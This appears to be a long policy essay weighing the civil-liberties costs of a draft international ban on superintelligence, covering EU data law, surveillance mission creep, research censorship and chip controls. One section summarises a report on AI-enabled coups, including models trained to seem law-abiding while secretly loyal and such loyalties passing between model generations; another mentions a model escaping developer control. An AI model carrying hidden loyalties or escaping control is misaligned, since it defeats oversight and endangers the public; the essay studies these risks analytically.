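### Continuous workload monitoring

The legality of workload monitoring would depend mostly on what the instruments recorded. Metering a whole building's electricity use would probably be lawful, since it would reveal almost nothing about any person. Inspectors probably could not lawfully read customers' files continuously at every covered cluster. Even if a cluster's size connected its owner to the danger, it would not connect the 2.5 million patients whose records a hospital used for training.

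Judges might not find that reading training data such as patients' lung scans violated the essence of Article 7, because *Schrems* and *Podchasov* were about communications. Health records are still among the most sensitive data, and inspectors would have to show why a random sample without names was not enough. A program that scanned everyone's chatbot conversations would face much greater legal risk because it would give officials general access to content.

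Automated checks that report only a suspected violation would fall between these cases. The CJEU might require safeguards like those it set for analyzing phone records, including specific and reliable criteria, no reliance on sensitive data alone, and a human check before anyone suffers consequences. Kimpson's power sensor could fit these safeguards better than software that reads documents. Its false alarms would still be a problem if each one gave inspectors a reason to open files.

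Prior approval is also hard to apply to continuous monitoring, because a judge can approve a request for one suspect's records but not every second of a camera feed. *Big Brother Watch* offers a possible solution, in which an independent body approves the whole program and the kinds of searches, then separately approves any search aimed at a particular person. The draft agreement does not require this second approval.

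### Whether a risk of extinction is a present threat

If ordinary rules did not permit the monitoring, a government could invoke national security, which the CJEU described in 2020 as protecting a country against activities that could seriously destabilize it or directly threaten its population. The disaster that Scher and colleagues fear would qualify.

Timing would be harder to establish. In a 2022 case brought by a man convicted of murder in Ireland, the CJEU said that a threat to national security, unlike the general and permanent risk of serious crime, requires "sufficiently concrete circumstances." A 10 percent chance of extinction at some unknown date looks closer to a permanent risk. A government would have a better case if it could point to something specific, such as a safety test in which a model escaped its developer's control, or intelligence about a secret training run.

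Supporters of a ban could reply that a threat need only be foreseeable and that waiting for a clearer sign might be fatal. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that distant dangers can create duties now, and held that Switzerland had violated the Convention by doing too little about climate change. But the judges could rely on a broad scientific consensus, while experts still disagree widely about the chance that AI will cause human extinction.

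A successful ban would also weaken the emergency argument for retention. After 15 years without a dangerous training run, the government would have to persuade reviewers that the threat was still present, even though the monitoring might have prevented such runs. I think the cases would allow emergency retention for months after a concrete warning, but not automatically for the decades a ban might last.

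National courts may allow more retention than European courts do. French authorities have said continuously since 1994 that the country faces a threat to national security, and France's highest courts have accepted general data retention on that basis. Rojszczak, in *National Security and Retention of Telecommunications Data*, criticizes the position of the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, and stresses that judges can still examine whether a threat is genuine and specific. Berthélémy and Lund say that retention on these grounds has become permanent in practice in Denmark as well. A time limit on retention offers little protection if officials can extend it every year by citing the same threat.

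Governments might also try to avoid CJEU review. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and many governments want future retention rules to exclude data kept for that purpose. EU communications privacy law currently applies when a government makes companies collect or hand over data for national security, but generally not when the government collects the data itself without imposing duties on the companies. Inspectors who installed their own sensors might therefore face fewer EU rules than a cloud provider ordered to keep logs. They would still have to satisfy the European Court of Human Rights and national constitutions.

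### Why a treaty would not avoid the test

An international agreement would have to comply with the Charter. In 2014 the EU and Canada signed an agreement under which Canada would receive data on passengers flying there from the EU, including their itineraries and payment details. Canada would screen the data automatically and keep it for five years. The European Parliament asked the CJEU to review the agreement, and in *Opinion 1/15* (2017) the Court held that the EU could not conclude it in that form.

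Supporters of a ban can take some encouragement from the reasoning. The Court accepted that Canada could screen every passenger before arrival, because everyone who crosses a border faces checks. Canada could also keep the data during a passenger's stay, though using them for further checks would generally require new grounds and prior independent approval. After passengers left, Canada could keep data only on those whom objective evidence linked to terrorism or serious crime.

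A similar rule for AI might let inspectors screen every large training run before it began. After an approved run finished, they would have to delete any personal data they had collected unless they had specific evidence of a violation. That would be a reasonable compromise for the hospital, although inspectors might lose records they needed if its model later proved dangerous.

*Opinion 1/15* would be a bigger obstacle to the draft agreement's requirement that the technical body send everything it learns to Washington and Beijing. The Court required Canada to protect European data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's own, and limited Canada's transfers of the data to other countries. In 2020 the CJEU struck down an arrangement for transferring data to the United States because of American surveillance powers. In 2025 Ireland's data regulator fined TikTok €530 million, partly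 because the company had not shown that Europeans' data were adequately protected when staff in China accessed them.

The EU could ask for a version of the agreement that kept raw files in Europe and gave the technical body only the results of each check. If negotiators refused, the EU might be unable to join. The United States and China could still apply the agreement to each other, but they would need another way to verify what European data centers were doing.

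## Whether enforcement powers would spread to other uses

Mission creep is the use of a power or a store of data for purposes beyond the one that justified it. A court that approves a register of AI chips in 2027, for example, cannot know what officials will use it for in 2040. Mission creep can happen when officials reuse data they already hold, apply a power to smaller matters and more people, or stretch a definition to cover new things. It can also happen when a power created for an emergency outlasts the emergency, or when an agency that has finished its original job looks for more work.

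Scholars often call the spread of a power to new uses function creep. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops observed that hundreds of publications a year complained about it, but none had examined the concept itself. Koops defines it as a change that people can contest because it transformed a system without their noticing, a definition the AI Now Institute quotes. An open vote to widen a power is therefore not function creep, even if the result is just as intrusive. The institute argues that function creep is normal for algorithmic systems because taking on new functions is one of their core features.

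### From serious crime to school places

Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (RIPA) set rules for covert surveillance, from phone tapping to following a suspect. The Independent reported that Parliament wrote it for nine government organizations, including the police and security services. It later covered 792 public authorities, 474 of them local councils.

Over two years, 372 British councils carried out surveillance under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act (RIPA) in 8,575 cases, according to a count by the campaign group Big Brother Watch in Statewatch's *The Grim RIPA*. That averages about one case a month for each council. Many cases involved benefit fraud or counterfeit goods, but 26 councils used the Act to catch people whose dogs had fouled the street, and seven used it to enforce the smoking ban, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Big Brother Watch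 demands greater transparency on use of RIPA powers*.

The Act let councils watch people to prevent or detect any crime or disorder, however minor, although ITV News' *Councils 'snooping' on public* (2012) called these anti-terror powers. Most councils therefore did not need to stretch the law.

One council did go beyond it. In 2008 Poole Borough Council suspected a mother, Jenny Paton, of giving a false address to get her child into a popular school. For three weeks an education officer checked on the family's two properties, and once followed Paton's car along ten roads. The council eventually accepted the address and offered the child a place. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled in *Ms. Jenny Paton and others vs. Poole Borough Council* (2010) that the surveillance was unlawful. The council had not shown that it was investigating a crime, and three of its five targets were children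 whom nobody suspected of anything. Paton could complain only because the council told her about the operation afterwards.

Since November 2012, councils have needed a magistrate's approval for this kind of surveillance, and they can generally use it only for offenses that carry a maximum sentence of at least six months. A law enforcing an AI ban could include both limits from the start. If it instead let officials search chip and cloud records "to detect crime," tax inspectors and copyright investigators would soon have good reasons to ask for access.

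### An emergency program that lasted

Soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NSA began collecting records of nearly all the calls that certain American phone companies handled. The president reauthorized the program every 30 to 45 days until 2006, when a secret court took over and renewed it about every 90 days. It was still running in 2014, when the chairman of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, presented the board's findings to Congress.

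The law behind the program, Section 215 of the Patriot Act, covered records "relevant" to an FBI investigation. The government argued that everyone's call records were relevant because some might later prove relevant. *Statement of David Medine* (2014) called this reading circular and unlimited in scope.

Analysts started from a number they reasonably suspected of links to terrorism, then looked up its contacts, those people's contacts, and one more layer. Suppose each number had been in touch with 100 others. Three steps would reach:

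100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 numbers

Two steps would reach 10,000, so the board wanted to remove the third. The NSA also kept the results in a separate store, which analysts could search without establishing new suspicion.

The board could not identify a single case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to an investigation. In seven years, the program had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack. The board found no deliberate misuse. Officials had acted in good faith, but the majority believed the law did not allow the program. Two of the five members opposed the recommendation to end it.

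A year later, the board listed that recommendation as "Not implemented," Common Dreams (2015) reported. Congress ended the bulk collection in June 2015, when Section 215 came up for renewal. Lawmakers had extended the section twice before, while the program was secret. The expiry date led them to make a real decision only after Edward Snowden had revealed the program to the public.

### Searching foreign intelligence for Americans

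Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Messages that Americans send to those foreigners are stored in the same databases, which the FBI can search by an American's name. The Record reports that the FBI searched the databases for defendants in the January 6 Capitol attack, people connected with the 2020 George Floyd protests, and a member of the House Intelligence Committee.

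The FBI searched Section 702 data for Americans 2,964,643 times in 2021, with a large share of those searches coming from one effort to find victims of foreign hackers. It then required agents to opt in before searching that data. The total fell to 119,383 in 2022, 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, according to the government's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. In 2025 it rose by a third, to 7,413. Only 28 percent of that year's searches returned any information.

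This is encouraging evidence that reform can reverse mission creep. A small software change seems to have prevented far more searches than years of instructions to agents did. Congress added tighter rules in 2024, including a near-ban on searches made only to find evidence of a crime, according to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 12th annual IC transparency report*.

But the program also grew in other ways. ExecutiveGov reports that the surveillance court approved a new category of collection for fighting drug trafficking. The 2024 law broadened which companies must help, adding service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. *The New York Times* reported that the change was aimed at data centers. Access to an inspector's equipment in the same buildings would be an obvious next request for an intelligence agency.

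### Spies among the inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a commission called UNSCOM to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM depended on governments for staff, equipment and intelligence. In March 1999 *The Washington Post* reported that American technicians who installed a radio network for UNSCOM's monitoring cameras had hidden antennas in the relay stations without telling UNSCOM. The antennas intercepted Iraqi military communications.

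By then the inspections had collapsed. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq let none back in for almost four years. Iraq had obstructed the inspections from the start, so the spying alone did not cause the collapse, but it showed that one of Iraq's main complaints was partly true. UNSCOM's successor employed its inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments, and its head, Hans Blix, wanted intelligence to flow only from governments to inspectors.

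The temptation to spy would be greater in a data center. An antenna in the Iraqi desert could pick up military radio traffic, while a device on a large cloud provider's network cables might have access to the files of thousands of companies. Either government could also suspect such spying without proof and expel the inspectors.

### Why other inspectorates kept to their purpose

The IAEA has inspected nuclear sites for more than six decades without becoming a general intelligence service. Iran has accused it of leaking information to enemies, which the agency denies. Its powers have grown, but mostly publicly and for the same purpose. After inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons program, the agency drew up a new agreement that gave it wider access to look for undeclared material. Each country decides whether to accept the agreement.

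The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons expanded its role in 2018, but the new work still concerned chemical weapons. Its members voted 82 to 24, over Russia's objections, to let it name those responsible for chemical attacks, and governments debated the change publicly. The organization might have been expected to move into other fields, because it has nearly finished its original job. The United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles in July 2023.

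American fusion centers had a looser mandate. States and cities set them up after 2001 to share information about terrorism, and many then moved on to ordinary crime. In 2012, a Senate subcommittee that had reviewed 13 months of their reporting found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat.

The IAEA's rules on information help explain its better record. Its standard inspection agreement limits it to the minimum information it needs. Scher and colleagues quote a sentence from the agreement requiring the agency to protect commercial secrets. The next sentence forbids the agency to share what it learns with any state, with narrow exceptions for its own board and staff, whereas Scher and colleagues would require such sharing.

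| | UNSCOM | IAEA | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the inspectors | Mainly their own governments | The agency | The technical body, plus the American and Chinese governments |
| Who gets the information | UNSCOM, with secret American interception alongside | Agency staff and board members who need it | The technical body and both governments |
| Value to outsiders | High, for military communications | Mostly low, because it concerns nuclear material | High, for code, data and finished models |

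Whether enforcement powers spread may depend most on how useful the collected information is for other purposes. A seal on a uranium drum shows whether someone has opened it, which is of no use to a tax office or a police force. A reading of a data center's total power use is similar. But a copy of a company's training code is valuable to almost every government and competitor, so it would need much stronger legal protection than nuclear inspectors have ever had to provide.

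### Openings in the draft agreement

The emergency clause allows the head of the technical body to change the main limits immediately for 30 days. If the limit for an unmonitored cluster fell from 16 H100-equivalents to one, five RTX 5090 gaming cards in one workshop would exceed it, and their owner would be keeping a covered cluster outside a declared facility. The American and Chinese governments could each veto the change, but the clause does not prevent the head from issuing it again on day 31. The NSA's phone program shows that officials can renew a short authorization for years.

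Permanent changes to the treaty would need the agreement of fewer countries than most treaties require. Amendments would take effect once the executive council agreed, and at first the council would consist only of the United States and China. Other countries could recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote. If Brazil joined a treaty about superintelligence, for example, those two governments could later widen it without Brazil's consent.

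The draft defines AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring "cognition, planning, learning," or acts in the physical, social or digital world. Scher and colleagues concede that this may be too broad, because it might include spellcheckers. The definition would do little harm in the draft, since the main duties depend on size thresholds for training runs or clusters. It would be more dangerous if a legislature copied it into a criminal law without those thresholds.

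Another definition would cause problems sooner. Under the draft, anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorization "shall be assumed" to be trying to create superintelligence. In the earlier hospital example, one pass through the patients' records took about 1.05 × 10^22 operations, so ten passes would take 1.05 × 10^23, slightly more than the limit for retraining an existing model. A prosecutor applying the same presumption would not have to prove that the hospital intended to create superintelligence.

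The draft sets no general limit on how governments may use the information collected. In a challenge inspection, inspectors could pass on only what was pertinent to the agreement. But the technical body would give the American and Chinese governments everything from routine monitoring "to support their independent verification efforts," and no clause forbids them to use it for trade disputes, immigration cases or spying. The draft does limit the use of military action, which no government may use as a pretext for regime change or seizing resources. A similar clause could cover data.

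Articles II to XV, which contain the working rules, provide no court review and no remedy for individuals. Governments could take disputes to the executive council. A researcher could ask the technical body to clarify or move the boundary of restricted research, but could not appeal the answer. Member countries could let their own courts review what their own officials did, but a judge in California could not order the technical body or the Chinese government to delete a file.

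### How research limits could become censorship

The draft sorts restricted research into "controlled" work, which researchers could continue if they made it available for official review, and "banned" work, which nobody could teach, publish, fund or host. Because the ban covers hosting, it would apply to websites such as GitHub, a code-sharing site that about 100 million developers used in 2023. GitHub's staff could not read everything those developers uploaded, so to avoid penalties the company would probably use software that blocked anything resembling a banned method, including some lawful work.

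The restrictions also cover research that would "undermine verification." The main example is training spread across unmonitored sites, but the phrase could also describe better encryption for network traffic or a way to hide a chip's computations from the chip's owner. Both can protect hospitals and dissidents. The technical body could extend the restrictions to them without changing the treaty's stated purpose, which makes this one of the easier routes for mission creep.

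The system would become general censorship only after several more decisions. Legislatures would have to make publication a crime, websites would have to filter uploads, and governments would have to block foreign sites that refused to filter. Officials would then have to use the same tools against material unrelated to dangerous AI. China already blocks foreign websites and has no independent courts that could stop the government. General censorship would face more obstacles in the United States, where a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The Supreme Court also held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement cannot override constitutional rights.

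American courts might still let the government block publication if they thought the danger was great enough. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, reasoning that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear annihilation. The order lasted about six months, until others published similar information and the government dropped the case. A judge who believed that a paper on training methods could lead to human extinction might reason the same way. The drafters also cite a 1951 law that lets the government forbid inventors to disclose their own inventions, which officials have used hundreds of times on patents related to cryptography.

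### How chip controls could spread to ordinary computers

To control computing in general, state officials would have to extend the controls from a few large facilities to millions of devices. The draft provides some of the tools for this. The technical body could limit the speed and precision of monitored chips, and the chips could include hardware that lets the executive council disable them remotely. The council could also cap how many AI chips factories make each year.

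The draft defines "advanced computer chips" as those made with 28-nanometer or newer manufacturing technology, which the industry introduced around 2011. That includes the main processors in nearly all current phones and laptops. Members could trade the non-AI chips freely among themselves but would need authorization to sell them to countries outside the agreement. The aim is to keep those countries from building dangerous AI, but the power to refuse authorization could also be used to punish a government over an unrelated dispute.

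Controlling computers inside member countries would be much harder. The council would have to lower the cluster limit permanently, legislatures would have to authorize searches of homes, and somebody would have to install monitoring software or replace the hardware. People would notice each step and could oppose it. A smaller expansion is more likely, in which officials lower the limit once or twice for technical-sounding reasons and police start requesting records that inspectors have already collected.

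### Which safeguards would work

An expiry date, or sunset clause, makes lawmakers vote to keep a power. Section 702, created in 2008, has one, and Congress has renewed the power repeatedly. In 2026 lawmakers postponed the deadline for months while they argued over reform, a delay Guariglia (2026) criticized in *The 702 Ultimatum*. By June 12, with the power due to lapse at midnight, attempts at another temporary extension had failed with opposition from both parties, according to the Associated Press' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) reported that Democrats had objected to President Trump's choice to oversee the intelligence agencies.

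Surveillance can continue after a lapse, because court approvals already in force can last until they expire. Still, the deadline gave critics bargaining power. The draft agreement has "unlimited duration," and any country that left would have to give up or disable its covered clusters. Its drafters worry that if one country withdrew and raced to build superintelligence, others might follow. An expiry date for the whole agreement could have a similar effect, but negotiators could avoid this by keeping the training limits permanent and making each surveillance power expire after, say, three years unless legislatures renewed it.

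Legal limits on the use of data are necessary, but a later legislature can remove them. American census law required confidentiality until Congress suspended the protection in 1942. Historians later found that the Census Bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area in 1943. A ban could reduce this danger by requiring officials to delete records early, so that a government that later changed the law could not recover them.

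Courts protect people best when someone argues against the government. The secret court that approved the phone program heard only from government lawyers, and it did not publish a full explanation of its legal reasoning until 2013, seven years after its first approval. Former judges of the court told the privacy board that hearing opposing views would have helped them judge new programs. A court overseeing an AI ban could have a permanent advocate for cloud customers and researchers, with access to the secret evidence. People whose files inspectors had opened should also be told once this would no longer harm an investigation, since Paton could not have won her case without knowing about the surveillance.

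Public reporting made it possible to measure the fall in FBI searches. Voluntary reporting would be much weaker. When Big Brother Watch asked public authorities how they used RIPA, seven refused to give details, including the BBC and the Royal Mail. An AI inspectorate could publish how many sites it entered, how often anyone read personal data, and how many requests it received from police and intelligence agencies. Watchdogs also need protection from the governments they oversee. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the privacy board that had criticized the phone program, leaving the board without a quorum.

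Technical limits are the hardest for a later official to undo if they are built into the instruments. A sensor that can measure only electric current cannot reveal a patient's name, whoever controls it, but software that searches chatbot conversations for banned AI research could search for political opinions after a single update. Enforcers would still want instruments they could update, because AI methods change quickly and a fixed sensor might miss the next way of training a model. A reasonable compromise would be to let inspectors update the software only after an independent body had examined the new version and published what data that version could collect.

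## Whether freedom would fare worse without a ban

Critics who object that a ban would reduce civil liberties also have to consider what would happen to those liberties without one. Supporters of a ban expect an unrestricted race to superintelligence to threaten freedom far more than inspectors would.

Scher and colleagues argue that if a company builds a superintelligence that does what its owners want, those owners could gain economic, military or technological power that nobody else could match. They expect a private company to build one first, perhaps in partnership with government agencies and with little public oversight, leaving control with "perhaps 1-10 individuals." They argue that a halt would give societies time to set up institutions that could govern such power.

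The drafters do not explain how they arrived at one to ten. The argument also holds only if the owners could control their superintelligence, which the drafters doubt. If nobody could control it, the drafters expect extinction, which would also end everyone's freedom. A person could find one of these dangers likely and the other far-fetched.

### How AI could help someone seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give a much fuller account in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought. They start from the fact that even a dictator needs soldiers to obey orders, officials to carry out policies, and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, and coups have failed because enough of them did. AI that could do their jobs would remove this check.

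Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could order that military and government AI systems be made loyal to one person instead of the law. Someone inside an AI company could train a model to seem law-abiding while secretly serving them. Because AI systems will help build their successors, a secret loyalty could pass from one generation of models to the next, and eventually into the systems that armies use. Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the best AI for hacking, designing weapons and planning strategy, and run huge numbers of copies before anyone else had anything comparable.

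The report's argument is based on how past coups have worked, since nobody has yet carried one out with AI. Its proposed remedies fall well short of a ban and include rules against AI helping with coups, audits to find secret loyalties, and sharing powerful capabilities among several institutions so that no small group has them alone. The report gives good reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show that only a ban could prevent it.

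### How governments already use AI for surveillance

Governments don't need superintelligence to watch people. Schneier's *AI and Spying* distinguishes surveillance, which records where people go and whom they contact, from spying, which is listening to what they say. Computers made mass surveillance cheap years ago, but mass spying still required people to listen, which is partly why the Stasi relied on so many informers. Existing AI can summarize conversations and sort millions of them by topic, so a government could search for people who had discussed a protest in the past month.

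China has gone furthest. *The Party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian security think tank ASPI, describes how the Communist Party uses language models and other AI to automate censorship, strengthen surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. Officials also use AI to predict demonstrations and monitor the moods of prison inmates, according to CNN's account of the report (Yeung, in *China's censorship and surveillance were already intense*). HRIC (2026), a monthly digest from the group Human Rights in China, reports that the authorities were still introducing new surveillance and censorship technology in July 2026.

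The July 2026 Schneier on Security essay *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* describes Lao Duan, who lost his job, could not repay his loans and ended up on a blacklist. When he visited Beijing, a camera system recognized his face at a major intersection. A large electronic billboard then displayed his face, name and citizen ID number, with a message calling him untrustworthy. China has more than 600 million surveillance cameras.

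The essay also cites a report that the US Department of Homeland Security is rapidly expanding its use of facial recognition and social media monitoring against immigrants, journalists and protesters, among others. American agencies can often buy the underlying data instead of getting a warrant. *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court filing by the civil-liberties groups ACLU and CDT, points out that no federal statute stops them from doing so, even when they would otherwise need a warrant or court order. The filing cites news reports that the Border Patrol has detained drivers over "suspicious" travel patterns, and that the State Department planned to use AI to find foreign students whose visas it would revoke.

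### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The groups filed that brief in a dispute over whether an AI company may refuse to help with domestic surveillance. In January 2026 the Pentagon asked to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes," according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected their use for fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he warned that powerful AI could assemble scattered, harmless-looking records into a complete picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale.

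The Pentagon's spokesman said it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. Amodei replied in effect that some mass surveillance is legal, because the law has not kept up with AI and agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing. If he is right, a contract that permits every lawful use allows a lot of surveillance.

On February 27 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed the Pentagon to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk," a label that lets the government exclude a company from defense contracts. The Pentagon then canceled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing the company's models, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the government's move against Anthropic.

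Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism. She found that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" (Huamani, *Judge*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation. The majority worried that "overly constrained" AI might shut down during a military operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse thinks the court probably will (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

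Supporters of a ban can argue from this that a company's promises protect freedom only weakly, since the government can punish the company and buy from a competitor. Critics can reply that the same officials would help enforce a ban. They can also point out that a ban on training would not have settled the dispute, which was about models the Pentagon already had.

### What a halt would leave in place

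The draft agreement would let everyone keep using existing AI, including police and intelligence agencies. A rough calculation shows how much spying that would allow. Suppose a government wanted an existing model with 70 billion parameters to read 10,000 words a day from each of 340 million people, or about 13,000 tokens each. Reading takes roughly two operations per parameter per token:

2 × (70 × 10^9) × 13,000 × (340 × 10^6) ≈ 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP per day

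At the speed the drafters assume, about 7,200 H100s, costing around $225 million at 2025 prices, could do this. A real system would be less efficient, and the government would still have to record the conversations. But the computing would be legal under the draft because it involves no training. Inspectors who visited the building and confirmed that the chips were only running an old model would find no violation.

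A halt would do more to stop AI from replacing the people who act on the surveillance. A government that can read every message still needs police to make arrests and soldiers to put down a revolt. Amodei thought in February 2026 that the best AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, so a ban might preserve the check that Davidson and his co-authors worry about losing. It might not preserve all of it, because the draft encourages specialized AI such as self-driving cars, and an army could try to improve its drones under the same exemption.

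Laws aimed at surveillance would deal with it more directly than a ban on advanced AI would. The July essay recommends bans on facial recognition, limits on how long anyone may keep data, and rules against the most invasive uses of AI. It also calls for breaking up powerful alliances between governments and technology companies. Legislatures could do all of this with or without a ban on advanced AI, and none of it requires a register of chips.

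A ban could also widen the gap between governments and everyone else. The draft offers military and intelligence data centers lighter inspections, while a university with more than 16 H100s would have to put them in a monitored facility. If governments obeyed the training limits, they would have no better models than the public. But a government that secretly trained a stronger model would have the exclusive access that *AI-Enabled Coups* warns about, and the ban would stop lawful competitors from catching up.

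Critics add that monitoring would certainly intrude on civil liberties, with inspectors opening files in the first year, while the catastrophe it is meant to prevent might never have come even without a ban. But people buy fire insurance without knowing whether they will have a fire, so uncertainty alone is a poor reason to refuse monitoring. The decision depends on how much liberty people would lose and how likely the catastrophe is, and people disagree about both. The drafters cite the US government's existing surveillance, including of its own residents, as a precedent for what a ban would need. A critic could reasonably take that precedent as a sign that the loss of liberty would be large.

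### Beijing's veto

The draft would give the Chinese government, which uses AI to censor its own citizens, as much power over the agreement as the United States. Because the executive council acts by consensus, China could block any change it disliked. If Congress discovered during a ban that inspectors were passing researchers' files to spies, and wanted the agreement to forbid it, American negotiators would need China's consent. China could also block the council from loosening limits on research into encryption, which helps dissidents as well as people hiding computations.

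The veto would protect Americans too. China could not tighten the permanent rules without Washington's agreement, and no council vote would oblige the United States to censor political speech. Two vetoes would mainly make the original text very hard to change, so privacy protections would have to be in it from the start. The present draft has few such protections.

Excluding China would avoid the veto but defeat the purpose, since Chinese companies could soon catch up with a paused United States. China's influence over AI also does not depend on a treaty. HRIC reports that a new global AI alliance launched in July, and worries that the political restrictions in Chinese models could affect AI elsewhere.

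People in China would gain little from either a ban or a race to build advanced AI. A ban would leave their government's surveillance as it is, and a race might give that government far more powerful tools.

### A comparison to fill in

A reader can weigh these arguments by estimating how much freedom people would lose over the next 100 years with and without a ban. One unit is the loss of all freedom for the average person for one year, so a total and permanent loss that began now would equal 100 units. Surveillance with existing AI would happen either way, so the comparison excludes it.

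Loss without a ban = 100 × p

Loss with a ban = (100 × q) + (c × L) + (a × s × D)

The table defines the letters and gives two sets of illustrative numbers. They are not forecasts and were chosen to show how the answer can change.

| What to estimate | Illustration: high risk, strong safeguards | Illustration: low risk, weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| p: chance that unrestricted AI permanently ends freedom, by extinction or by dictatorship | 10% | 1% |
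| q: the same chance with a ban, including the years after it ends | 5% | 0.5% |
| c: share of freedom that monitoring takes from the average person | 0.5% | 2% |
| L: length of the ban | 20 years | 50 years |
| a: chance that the enforcement powers turn into general repression | 3% | 10% |
| s: share of freedom lost if they do | 50% | 50% |
| D: how long the repression lasts | 30 years | 50 years |
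| **Loss without a ban** | **10 units** | **1 unit** |
| **Loss with a ban** | **5 + 0.1 + 0.45 = 5.55 units** | **0.5 + 1 + 2.5 = 4 units** |

The ban protects freedom in the first illustration. In the second, monitoring and repression cause a loss of 3.5 units, seven times the 0.5 units of loss that the ban prevents by lowering the risk of catastrophe. Most of the difference between the two illustrations comes from the chance of catastrophe. With a 10 percent risk and the weak safeguards, the ban is still slightly better for freedom, with a loss of 8.5 units compared with 10 without a ban. With a 1 percent risk and the strong safeguards, the losses are about the same, at 1.05 units with a ban and 1 without.

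Those results assume that a ban halves the risk, which nobody can show. If hidden clusters or better training methods made the ban useless, q would equal p, and any surveillance would be a net loss.

The answer can also reverse if repression under the ban is permanent. Supporters of a ban usually treat extinction or an AI-backed dictatorship as permanent and surveillance as something a later government could undo. But if the enforcement powers in the weak-safeguards case led to total repression that lasted all 100 years, and unrestricted AI carried a 10 percent risk, the loss would be 5 + 1 + 10 = 16 units with the ban and 10 without it. The time horizon matters too. Over 1,000 years, the loss would be smaller with the ban even in the second illustration, at 8.5 units against 10, because the ban's repression ends after 50 years while a catastrophe does not.

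A longer ban allows more time to make AI safe, but it also gives more governments a chance to misuse the enforcement system. If the probability of misuse were 0.2 percent a year, the cumulative probability would be about 4 percent over 20 years and nearly 10 percent over 50. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk from AI substantially but might not be enough. They want leaders to be ready for a long halt that could be shortened later.

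However, c is an average, so it doesn't show how the loss of freedom is distributed. The 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences are fewer than one in 100,000 of the world's population, so they could lose most of their freedom without noticeably changing c. Someone who thinks a government must never do certain things to a minority, whatever the benefit to everyone else, would have to rule those things out before calculating c. EU law does this when it protects the essence of a right.
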